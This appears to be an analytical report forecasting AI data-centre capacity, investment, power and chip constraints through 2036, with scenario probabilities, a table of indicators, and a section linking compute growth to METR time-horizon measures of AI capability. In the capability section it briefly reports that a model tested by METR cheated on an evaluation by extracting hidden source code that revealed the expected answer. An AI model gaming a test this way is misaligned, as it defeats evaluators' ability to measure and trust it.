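This scenario doesn't need much beyond current plans. Adding 80 GW between the end of 2026 and 2030 costs about $3.6 trillion. The IEA expects another $4 trillion of investment related to all kinds of data centres by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The scenario also needs power for an average of about 20 GW of new AI sites a year and assumes that state pauses stay short. Because it uses a constant growth rate, it adds fewer of those sites in the early years. If companies added 20 GW every year instead, capacity in 2028 would be about 80 GW rather than 69 GW, with the same total in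 2030.

The largest AI developers would hit the limit before the rest of the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's share had been growing because it quadrupled its computing each year. If both companies quadrupled their computing every year while the world total grew 1.8x a year, they would need the entire supply in a little over two years. Their growth would have to slow by about 2028, even if they outbid everyone else.

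Most earlier forecasts were too low, though much of the error came from starting figures that forecasters have since corrected. This forecast assumes AI growth will slow just as spending reaches a record. The IEA itself sees room for faster growth once bottlenecks ease, so the estimate is stronger for 2030 than for 2036.

### Investment contraction

CSIS based its short-boom scenario on the dot-com years, although it said the scenario went against most conventional wisdom. The finances have weakened since then. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that five large technology companies' capital spending would overtake their operating cash in the third quarter, and spending at the four largest did overtake it. Investors have already turned against some smaller companies. Asianet Newsable reports that a fund holding AI infrastructure companies had lost over 43% of its value in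 2026 by the time the IEA published its outlook.

In this scenario, one or two AI developers earn less than they need to pay for their computing contracts in late 2027. Lenders raise their rates, and cloud companies cut their budgets for 2028. Construction already under way still adds about 8 GW that year. From 2029 to 2031, new sites only replace those that close, and owners swap about one chip in 20 each year for one that does three times as much work per watt. Companies start building again in 2032, first at sites that already have power.

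Electricity and chips are no longer scarce during the stall, and few developers need new permits. The scenario depends almost entirely on AI revenue falling well short of the roughly $10 billion a year needed per gigawatt.

Demand showed no such weakness in 2026. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30%, according to Epoch AI, even though far more chips were in use. A complete stall would also require an extreme fall in spending. Replacing one chip in 20 across 60 GW costs about $90 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the four largest companies may spend in 2027. American telecommunications companies cut their network spending by only about half after 2000. If AI companies made a similar cut from $1 trillion, they could still add 11 GW a year and reach about 82 GW in 2030. The 60 GW path is a severe contraction, and a typical contraction would probably leave capacity between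 that path and supply-limited growth.

### Blocked and relocated

Local opposition postponed 4 GW of US projects in the first quarter of 2026, according to McKinsey, whose slowest scenario includes public concern among its causes. In this scenario, governors impose their pauses in 2027, after the November votes, but most sites due to open by 2028 already have permits. More states adopt strict rules in 2028 and 2029, or a new president signs a national moratorium. From 2031 the United States builds only a quarter of what it otherwise would.

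The global effect depends on the US share of AI computing, which the electricity estimates assumed was half. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports, based on customs records, that 72% of AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The calculation below uses 72% and assumes that a third of the lost capacity reopens abroad.

| | To 2030 | 2031–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| World additions in supply-limited growth | 80 GW from the end of 2026 | 157 GW |
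| US share at 72% | 58 GW | 113 GW |
| Lost in the United States | 21 GW (36%) | 85 GW (75%, assumed) |
| Rebuilt abroad | 7 GW | 28 GW |
| Net loss to the world | 14 GW | 57 GW |

The 36% is the share lost in the most severe permission estimate, where pauses reach nearly every large market. Other countries therefore have to host about 35 GW of relocated capacity by 2036, on top of what they would build anyway.

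The Gulf states have land, capital and governments that want the projects. In 2025 the Emirati company G42 announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners and planned to open the first 200 MW in 2026. Humain, a Saudi state company, is targeting about 6 GW by 2034. Power can come from domestic gas or solar farms with large batteries. Masdar, an Emirati energy company, is building 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to supply 1 GW around the clock.

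War is the main risk to building in the Gulf. The IEA notes that data centres have become targets in conflict zones. In April 2026, Epoch AI said a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the global buildout, but could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Exporting American chips to the Gulf also requires approval from the US government, which might still grant it even if it were hostile to data centres at home.

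China has the opposite problem, with ample power but too few chips. It added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, and coal should supply about half the electricity for its AI data centres by 2030, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that controls on equipment exports prevent Chinese companies from making AI chips at scale. Chinese chips also use more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI's data imply that Huawei's 910C does about 77% as much work as an H100 on the same power.

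Smuggling is unlikely to bring China the millions of chips it would need to significantly narrow the gap with large US companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. China can therefore build for its own market but can host almost none of the capacity that leaves the United States. If a crisis in Taiwan stopped chip production, China would also suffer more than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's exposure to chip supply shocks at 2.7 times the US level.

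Other regions have less room for new data centres. Developers in Canada plan 11 GW of gas plants for data centres, while those outside North America plan only 4 GW, TRT Haber reports. Planned data centres in Denmark and Finland already far exceed what the grid can support. Malaysia has been a popular place to build, but advanced chips shipped there have required a US licence since November. Residents of Johor, its main data centre region, protested in February over water use, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Google is building a gigawatt-scale site in Visakhapatnam, India.

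| Region | Main obstacle | Relocated capacity by 2030 | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf states | war, US export approval | 2–4 GW | 8–15 GW |
| India and Southeast Asia | grids, water, export licences | 1–3 GW | 8–15 GW |
| Canada | turbines, pipelines | 1–2 GW | 5–10 GW |
| Europe | grid connections | 0–1 GW | 2–6 GW |
| China | chips, export rules | 0 GW | 0 GW |
| Total | | 4–10 GW | 23–46 GW |

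These figures are judgements, and their midpoints roughly match the 7 GW and 35 GW that the scenario requires. Relocation can replace some of the lost US construction, but the path could fall well below 210 GW if war closed the Gulf or Europe adopted its own limits.

The scenario also requires opposition to stay strong for a decade, even after states write their new rules and even if the industry pays its grid costs. Opponents would probably need another motive for that, such as job losses or a serious AI accident.

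### Efficiency replaces construction

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed close to the best American models and reportedly took far less computing to train. Some investors concluded that developers would no longer need so many data centres. The IEA's High Efficiency case is based on a milder form of this idea.

In this scenario, companies spend 2027 completing the sites they have already contracted for. During 2028 cheap models become good enough for most customers, and developers cancel sites they have not started. From 2029 they mainly replace old chips in existing buildings. Replacing a sixth of the chips in 76 GW of sites each year costs roughly $370 billion, so chip and memory makers stay busy and must keep improving their products quickly, but developers need few new power plants, permits or loans.

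This requires fast algorithmic progress. Published estimates of how quickly such progress cuts the computing needed for a given result range from about 3x to 60x a year, mainly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it compares | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| About 3x a year | computing needed to predict text equally well, mostly before 2024 | better model designs and initial training |
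| About 6x a year | computing needed for the same score across many tests | also better data and later training |
| 16–60x a year | computing used by the cheapest new model that matches an older leading one | also learning from stronger models |

The lowest estimate, from the research the IEA cites, covers a narrow skill and leaves out most of the recent methods that teach models to reason. The estimate of about 6x includes those methods because test scores reflect them.

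The highest estimate, by the researcher Aaron Scher, measures how little compute developers need to catch up with an older model. Suppose a company uses 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, then uses 10^24 FLOP to train a small one on its answers. If the small model scores as well, it appears to be 100 times as efficient, but nobody could have trained it that way without the large one. Catching up is also easier because developers know what is possible and can train specifically for the tests. The high estimate is therefore useful for predicting when many companies will have an existing capability, but 3x to 6x is a better guide for new capabilities.

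The cost of using a model is another measure, and it matters most for electricity. Epoch AI finds that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. The IEA says energy per task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Both declines reflect better chips and smaller models as well as better methods.

### Does cheaper AI reduce total use?

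Cheaper AI might also attract so much extra use that total consumption rises. Economists call this the rebound effect, and its size decides whether efficiency can replace construction:

growth of electricity use = growth of tasks ÷ growth of tasks per unit of energy

If each task needed a tenth as much energy in 2025 and AI-focused sites still used 50% more electricity, total work must have grown about 15-fold. The IEA reports that the major model providers had three times as many active users as a year earlier, so each user would have needed about five times as much work. The calculation treats all the electricity as serving users and all tasks as alike. Work per user could grow this much because of the shift to heavier tasks, such as coding by agents.

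Price was only one cause of this growth, because the models also became more capable. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) finds that larger models and the demand they create have outweighed efficiency savings. Similarly, CSIS found little sign that companies cut their plans in response to DeepSeek, and argued that lower costs would make more uses of AI worthwhile.

Supply data from 2026 also show a strong rebound. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6x, because newer chips have better memory and connections. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, still seemed to be growing much faster than supply.

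Efficiency gains have nearly offset growth in computing before. Between 2010 and 2018, the work done in the world's data centres grew more than sixfold while their electricity use rose only about 6%, according to a 2020 study in *Science* led by Eric Masanet. Companies were moving work from underused servers to efficient cloud sites, and demand grew far more slowly than demand for AI does now. Something similar could happen with AI once most people and companies have all the help they can use. Agents make that point harder to reach because they can create work for one another without a person reading every result.

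### How one scenario can lead to another

A scenario may not last until 2036. Rapid growth could end in a contraction, but the capacity already built would remain. If supply kept pace until the end of 2029, capacity would reach 152 GW. If it then stalled for three years, it would still be close to the 159 GW that supply-limited growth reaches in 2032.

A contraction also makes later growth cheaper, because a site that already has a building and power needs only new servers. With $1 trillion, a company could refit 34 GW of existing sites or build 22 GW of new ones. Shortages would probably return once companies had filled the empty sites, because memory and turbine makers would have cancelled their expansion during the slump.

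Supply-limited growth could turn into the faster scenario after 2030 if new factories and transmission lines open while demand is still strong. If governments block new sites, owners have more reason to replace old chips early, which raises performance per watt and leads towards the efficiency scenario. A long pause could also cause a contraction by leaving finished sites without power or income while their owners still have to repay lenders.

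Other sequences are less likely. The industry couldn't move straight from a deep contraction to 1.5x growth, because orders for turbines and memory plants take years to fill. A long period of flat capacity would also delay such growth, since utilities would stop preparing for new sites.

### How likely each scenario is

The IEA, McKinsey and CSIS publish their scenarios without probabilities. The probabilities below are judgements about which scenario will best describe each period, and no model produced them.

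| Scenario | 2027–2030 | 2031–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply keeps pace | 20% | 15% |
| Supply-limited growth | 50% | 35% |
| Investment contraction | 20% | 25% |
| Blocked and relocated | 5% | 15% |
| Efficiency replaces construction | 5% | 10% |

Supply-limited growth is the most likely scenario to 2030 because memory, turbines and grid connections all have known lead times, and companies already have most of the money and permits they need until 2028. Faster growth gets a 20% probability because AI-focused sites grew at that faster rate in 2025 and forecasters have often been too cautious. The main evidence for a contraction is that the largest companies now spend more than their operations bring in.

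The probabilities are more even after 2030, when today's orders no longer determine what companies build. Blocked construction becomes more likely because sites opening then still need approval. The efficiency scenario also becomes more likely because demand has more time to saturate, but only reaches 10% because of the strong rebound in 2025 and 2026.

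## Choosing and reading the indicators

Most news about data centres fits several of the five scenarios equally well. Record capital spending, for example, could mean that companies are building faster, or only that memory costs more. A short list of indicators, with thresholds set in advance, makes it easier to tell which scenario the industry is following.

### What makes an indicator useful

A reading is informative if it is much more likely under one scenario than under another. Negative free cash flow currently fails this test. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports that S&P Global Ratings expects six large technology companies to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. This could happen whether supply keeps pace or holds growth back, so another negative quarter is weak evidence for either scenario.

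An indicator should also change early. Electricity use at AI sites is a close measure of what the scenarios describe, but annual figures arrive after the year ends. Construction starts give an earlier signal, because a data centre that opens today follows from a decision made two years ago, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026).

Developers benefit from appearing to make progress, so a good indicator is hard to fake. Cleanview records a construction start only when satellite images show foundations and steel, and ignores land clearing. Large payments are also good evidence. MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026) reports that GE Vernova has a contract for just under 8 GW at one SoftBank site in Ohio and has already collected more than half of the contract's value.

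Other contracts are less binding than they look. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceX into 2029. But after the initial terms end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026).

Satellite data also have limits. Epoch AI combines images with permits and company disclosures, then uses models to estimate each site's power and computing capacity. An image of a finished building can't show whether a memory shortage has left half the racks empty.

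### Updating the odds

Suppose that investment contraction and supply-limited growth start at even odds. A cut in planned capital spending has a 60% chance under the contraction and a 15% chance under supply-limited growth. Seeing a cut changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance under contraction ÷ chance under supply-limited growth) = 1 × (60% ÷ 15%) = 4

The contraction is now four times as likely as supply-limited growth. If no cut comes, the ratio is 40% ÷ 85%, so the odds of a contraction against supply-limited growth fall to about 1 to 2.

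The five scenarios start with different probabilities. To update them, we multiply each starting probability for 2027–2030 by the assumed chance of a cut under that scenario, then divide by the sum of the products (24.5%) so that the results add up to 100%.

| Scenario | Before | Chance of a cut | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply keeps pace | 20% | 5% | 1.0% | 4% |
| Supply-limited growth | 50% | 15% | 7.5% | 31% |
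| Investment contraction | 20% | 60% | 12.0% | 49% |
| Blocked and relocated | 5% | 30% | 1.5% | 6% |
| Efficiency replaces construction | 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 10% |

One spending cut makes the contraction the most likely scenario, with a probability slightly below 50%. A cut should count only if cloud growth slows at about the same time, because companies may not admit to weak demand. Late deliveries caused Microsoft's cut in October, which was a sign of short supply. The company spent about $45.2 billion in the quarter instead of the planned $50 billion, while revenue from its Azure cloud business grew 48%, according to 王.

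### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the ratios for several indicators works only if the indicators are independent within each scenario. Suppose memory prices also fall, which has a 50% chance under the contraction and 12.5% under supply-limited growth. That is another ratio of 4, so simple multiplication gives odds of 16 to 1.

But cloud companies buy a great deal of memory, and a cut in their spending lowers its price in any scenario. Suppose that once a cut has happened, memory prices fall 80% of the time under the contraction and 60% of the time under supply-limited growth. The price fall then multiplies the odds by only 1.33, and the correct result is about 5 to 1. (These figures fit the original 50% and 12.5% if prices fall without a cut only 4–5% of the time.)

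TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) shows how closely the two indicators are connected. It estimates that memory and flash storage will take 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, as their total spending rises 50%. For every $100 they spend in 2026, they would spend $150 in 2027, including $102 on memory and storage. Their spending on everything else would fall from $53 to $48 (own arithmetic). If that forecast is roughly right, much of the growth in spending pays for higher prices, and a gigawatt will cost more than the $45 billion assumed earlier.

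Other indicators also share causes. Turbine waits and shortfalls in capacity auctions both depend on demand for new power plants, while borrowing costs and share prices both reflect investors' confidence. A simple precaution against counting the same cause twice is to group indicators by cause and let only the strongest reading in each group change the odds.

### What the latest readings show

US developers started 11.7 GW of data centres in the second quarter of 2026, 8.4 GW in the third and 4.6 GW in October alone, according to Cleanview. Three buildings made up over a third of October's total (own arithmetic), so a few large projects can distort the figure for a single quarter.

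US construction starts can be compared with the rates the scenarios require. If the United States builds 50% to 72% of the world's new AI capacity and AI accounts for three-quarters of US data centre construction, supply-limited growth needs about 3–4 GW of US starts a quarter for sites opening in 2028, and "supply keeps pace" needs 6–8 GW (own arithmetic).

Recent construction starts exceed the higher figure. Developers have 58 GW under construction, slightly more than the 56 GW that the electricity tally allowed for all new US data centres by the end of 2030. Either that tally is too low, or many of these buildings will wait for power or fill up slowly. A fall in starts could signal a slowdown, but starts can't distinguish between the two growth scenarios. The share of the 58 GW that is drawing power by the end of 2028 would be a better test.

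Epoch AI tracks 99 operating and planned AI sites with a combined 20.4 GW of capacity. In September it estimated that the 86 sites it then covered held 44% of the world's AI computing. If the 99 sites hold 44–50% of that computing and use a similar share of the power, the world has about 41–46 GW of AI capacity (own arithmetic). Supply-limited growth implies 40 GW at the end of 2026 and "supply keeps pace" implies 45 GW, so this estimate doesn't yet distinguish between the two scenarios. Later readings should compare the same sites, because the total also rises when Epoch AI adds sites to its database.

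GE Vernova signed contracts for 52 GW of gas turbines in the first nine months of 2026, and only about a fifth of its gas customers operate data centres, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). dpa-AFX's *KI-Stromhunger* (2026) reports that the company expects to have at least 130 GW under contract at the end of 2026. It expects at least 150 GW a year later, which would effectively sell it out through 2032, according to MarketBeat. At least 90 GW of that would be in its order backlog, and most of the rest would be reservations, which are weaker evidence than orders.

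The shortfall in PJM's capacity auctions is a better indicator than the price. In the July auction for capacity at peak demand, the price reached its cap of $325 per megawatt-day, and supply fell 6,831 MW short of the reliability requirement (PJM, 2026). The price was 2.5% lower than in the previous auction only because the cap had fallen, while the shortfall had grown from about 6,500 MW. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM has proposed a special auction to cover the gap.

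Capital spending at five large technology companies exceeded their operating cash by $14 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (Murugaboopathy, 2026, *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*). The companies have already cut share buybacks by 83% to $13.6 billion, so larger deficits will require more borrowing, new shares or savings.

In June, Epoch AI projected that Alphabet's spending would overtake its cash in early 2027 and that Meta's would do so in the third quarter of 2027. Both had negative free cash flow by the third quarter of 2026, although a $5.2 billion European Union fine contributed to Alphabet's deficit. Amazon usually collects much of its cash in the fourth quarter, so comparisons should use the same quarter of the previous year. Free cash flow leaves out most of the cost of new leases, and FactSet (2026) says these companies are leasing more.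 A company could therefore improve this indicator by leasing its chips instead of buying them.

A contraction would probably start among indebted companies, including AI cloud firms, which rent out chips. Investors sold shares of two of the best-known AI cloud firms, CoreWeave and Nebius, in autumn 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. If lenders and investors required a return of 13% instead of 10%, a one-gigawatt site would have to earn about $11 billion a year instead of the usual $10 billion (own arithmetic). Many firms could absorb that, so a failure to refinance is a stronger signal than a small rise in interest rates.

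The latest rental price is also far from indicating a contraction. A B200, one of Nvidia's recent chips, rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), well above the roughly $3.60 per chip-hour a new site needs to break even.

The delays and thresholds in the table are judgements. "Growth" means both "supply keeps pace" and supply-limited growth.

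| Indicator | Latest reading | Publisher | Delay | What would count as news | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US construction starts | 8.4 GW in the third quarter, 4.6 GW in October | Cleanview | about a month | under 4 GW for two quarters | growth from contraction or blocked construction |
| AI capacity tracked by satellite | 20.4 GW at 99 sites | Epoch AI | one to three months | estimated world total over 60 GW at the end of 2027 | supply keeps pace from supply-limited growth |
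| Gas turbine orders and waits | 52 GW of contracts in nine months; six-year wait | GE Vernova; Wood Mackenzie | one to three months | contracts under 30 GW a year; or waits under four years while orders stay high | contraction from growth; supply keeps pace from supply-limited growth |
| Time to grid connection | about two years for the PJM study | PJM | up to a year | PJM finishes its first one-year studies on time | supply keeps pace from supply-limited growth |
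| Capacity auction | $325 per megawatt-day, 6.8 GW short | PJM | days | shortfall over 10 GW or under 3 GW | supply-limited growth from the others |
| Memory contract prices | up 10–20% in the fourth quarter (forecast) | TrendForce | weeks | a fall before the end of 2027 | contraction from growth |
| Chip rental prices | B200 at $9.52 an hour | several price indexes | a day to a week | all models down by a third in six months | contraction from growth |
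| Capital spending against operating cash | $14 billion deficit in nine months | company accounts | about a month | two large companies cut plans as cloud growth slows | contraction from growth |
| Borrowing costs of AI cloud firms | yields not estimated here; shares fell in autumn | bond markets | none | yields up 3 percentage points in six months, or a failed refinancing | contraction from growth |
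| Projects stopped by opposition | 2.3 GW delayed before the election | SemiAnalysis | months | over 5 GW cancelled in a year, or starts halve only in states with pauses | blocked and relocated from the others |
| Price of a fixed AI capability | falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year | Epoch AI | months | falls at least tenfold while AI electricity use grows under 10% | efficiency from growth |
| Electricity use at AI-focused sites | up 50% in 2025 | IEA | several months | growth over 45% or under 20% in 2027 | supply keeps pace, or a stall, from supply-limited growth |

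### Readings that mislead

Companies can announce many times the capacity they operate. SpaceX had 1.7 GW on 30 September 2026, and Elon Musk expects at least 13 GW by the end of 2027. SemiAnalysis has identified more than 9 GW across SpaceX's sites, including 3.6 GW under construction, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Could Match Google’s 27-Year Data Center Buildout In 18 Months*.

The 1.7 GW plus all the capacity under construction comes to 5.3 GW (own arithmetic), so most of the increase depends on sites that SpaceX had not started. SemiAnalysis still considers the target achievable because SpaceX builds some sites in four to five months. Most developers are slower, so their announced capacity is unlikely to open within a year if it isn't already under construction. Musk also says Anthropic will probably want another 10 GW, but Anthropic has not announced such an order.

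Connection requests overstate demand because developers apply in several places at once. A drop in requests can reflect better rules rather than weaker demand. AEP Ohio's queue of requests shrank by more than half after the utility introduced stricter contract terms.

Memory prices can rise more slowly while a shortage gets worse. IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026) reports increases of about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, with about 20% forecast for the fourth. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives a lower TrendForce forecast of 10–15%. Yet Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026) reports that industry sources expect leading manufacturers' memory supply to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. Price caps in long-term contracts partly explain the slowdown,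 much as PJM's cap hides a growing shortfall.

TrendForce expects quarterly DRAM price rises to slow to 0–5% in the second half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). A fall in late 2027 would be more worrying than the fall TrendForce forecasts for 2028. In its pessimistic scenario, prices fall early because server makers run down their stocks, AI cloud firms invest less and export rules tighten, according to 聯合新聞網's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下* (2026).

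Falling chip rental prices can mean a glut or better chips. Suppose an old chip rents for $4 an hour and produces 1 million tokens in that time. A new one rents for $8 an hour but produces 4 million, so its tokens cost $2 per million instead of $4. The old chip's owner has to halve the rent to compete, even if demand for AI hasn't changed. In a glut, the new chip's rent falls too. S&P Global Energy now publishes daily prices per chip-hour and per million tokens for four Nvidia chips, which should make the two cases easier to tell apart.

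Even a fall in rents for both old and new chips may not last. Rents for the B200 and the older H100 fell to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter of 2026 and later recovered, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). The table therefore sets the threshold at a fall of a third across all chip models.

The measured rental price also depends on the index chosen. In mid-October, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An observer who switched from transaction prices to advertised prices would see a 29% rise even if neither had changed (own arithmetic).

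Rising electricity bills are poor evidence of a power shortage because they also reflect fuel costs and grid repairs, and because auction prices take time to reach customers. The July 2026 auction covers 2028–2029, so its prices will affect bills about two years later. Bills could also rise in a contraction if utilities had built plants for data centres that never opened.

Electricity bills are more useful as an early warning of political opposition. PJM's market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the July capacity auction's cost to data centres (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Before the November votes, the share of US adults who consider data centres mostly bad for the environment had already risen from 39% in January to 54% in the summer, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI data centers near you* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

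### Checklist for 2027, 2028 and 2030

The four slower scenarios predict almost the same capacity in 2028, so we can't use total capacity to tell them apart until later. The earlier checks therefore use signs of what is holding growth back.

| Date | What to check | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| January–February 2027 | spending plans of the four largest companies | about $1 trillion fits both growth scenarios; under $800 billion would suggest a contraction |
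| January–March 2027 | end of the initial terms of Anthropic's SpaceX contracts | cancellation without a replacement would suggest a contraction |
| 31 May 2027 | Texas legislation on data centres | a pause with no end date makes blocked construction more likely |
| Fourth quarter of 2027 | memory contract prices | a fall points to weak demand, since few new factories will have opened |
| End of 2027 | estimated world AI capacity | over 60 GW favours "supply keeps pace" |
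| First half of 2028 | memory contract prices | a fall is normal as supply grows; a further rise means the shortage is lasting |
| End of 2028 | the 58 GW under construction in the United States in November 2026 | over 45 GW drawing power means the electricity tally was too low; under 30 GW means power, money or permits are holding sites back |
| End of 2028 | PJM's first one-year grid studies | finishing on time makes faster growth after 2030 more likely |
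| End of 2028 | world AI capacity | about 100 GW fits "supply keeps pace"; 60–69 GW fits all the others |
| During 2030 | free cash flow of the largest companies | a deficit that persists after the recovery S&P expects by 2029 raises the risk of a later contraction |
| During 2030 | turbine waits and high-bandwidth memory prices | if both remain high, supply is probably still the main limit |
| End of 2030 | world AI capacity | about 230 GW fits "supply keeps pace", 110–120 GW supply-limited growth or blocked construction, 76 GW efficiency and 60 GW a contraction |
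| End of 2030, if capacity is 110–120 GW | where developers are building | a sharp fall only in states with strict rules favours blocked construction |
| End of 2030, if capacity is 60–76 GW | how many old chips owners replace each year | about one in six favours efficiency; about one in 20 favours a contraction |

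## Converting computing growth into dates for AI capabilities

To predict when an AI capability will arrive under each of the five scenarios, a forecaster needs a measure of capability and a rule that links it to compute. Under the simplest published rule, capability growth slows in proportion to any slowdown in compute growth. The rule holds only if AI systems can't speed up AI research enough to make up for scarce chips, and measurements from autumn 2026 have weakened the case for that assumption.

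### Measuring capability by task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by a model's time horizon. It gives the model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task's difficulty by how long it took human testers. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% time horizon is shorter, because the model has to succeed more often.

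*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, but METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable on that set, called Time Horizon 1.1 in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

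METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that on the new set, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and time horizons double every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier ones. Doubling every four months from 12 hours in February gives about 40 hours in September, when OpenAI released Astra (own arithmetic).

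Models do worse when success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Dates based on time horizons therefore apply to well-specified technical work, and models will probably take longer to become capable of work that depends on judgement.

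### A rule linking compute to time horizon

The rule comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They begin with two equations. In the first, a model's time horizon Y depends on its effective compute, with C for training compute and A for the gain from better methods:

Y = F(A × C)

In the second, methods improve faster when a developer has more experimental compute E:

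yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. The equation does not include researchers' own work. Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing for experiments is the bottleneck, which rules out a software feedback loop. Some historical evidence supports this assumption. Methods have improved about as fast as hardware in fields as different as chess programs and mathematical optimisation, and Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* tentatively takes this as a sign that hardware drives the improvement in methods.

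The next step converts the equations into growth rates. If γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, then:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Dividing the second equation by A shows that methods improve at a rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That rate stays constant only if the top and bottom grow equally fast, so A settles into growing λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of the developer's research computing, C and E grow at the same rate, and the result is:

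growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research computing

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and research compute both grew at steady rates, with the horizon doubling about every seven months. Both rates can be steady only if γ is constant. With γ constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. These are compound rates, so halving a rate means taking the square root of the yearly multiple, and growth of 4x a year becomes 2x a year.

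Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and use 0.95 for λ/β. About half of the growth in time horizon therefore comes directly from training compute and half from better methods (own arithmetic). When they add researchers to the second equation and let staff grow 1.6x a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

### The test on two model families

If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose members differ mainly in size. They estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other tests. For Llama they also ran METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

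Whitfill and colleagues fitted one slope to 30 data points, letting each combination of family and test start from its own level. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906), but the time horizon levelled off at the top of the compute range. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the largest model had too little data for its size. They therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have produced an equally good model. This raised the R² to 0.949, but some levelling remained.

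Two families are a small sample, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the result decisive. The levelling also matters for the forecast, because when they fitted a curve instead of a straight line, the projected delay a compute slowdown causes in AI's ability to do one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

### The forecast under OpenAI's spending plan

To produce dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its computing costs, as reported by The Information in September 2025. In that projection, growth stays close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. They assumed growth would continue at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030. On this path, AI completes one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, one-month tasks arrive seven years later than the trend implies. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress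 towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

OpenAI's spending target was later reported as $600 billion, well above the $350 billion in The Information's headline. If both totals cover 2026 to 2030, spending grows by 1.9x a year instead of about 1.6x. If each dollar also buys 1.35x as much computing every year, time horizons grow almost a fifth faster until 2030 (own arithmetic). The date for one-month tasks would then be earlier, unless a sharper slowdown follows the larger plan.

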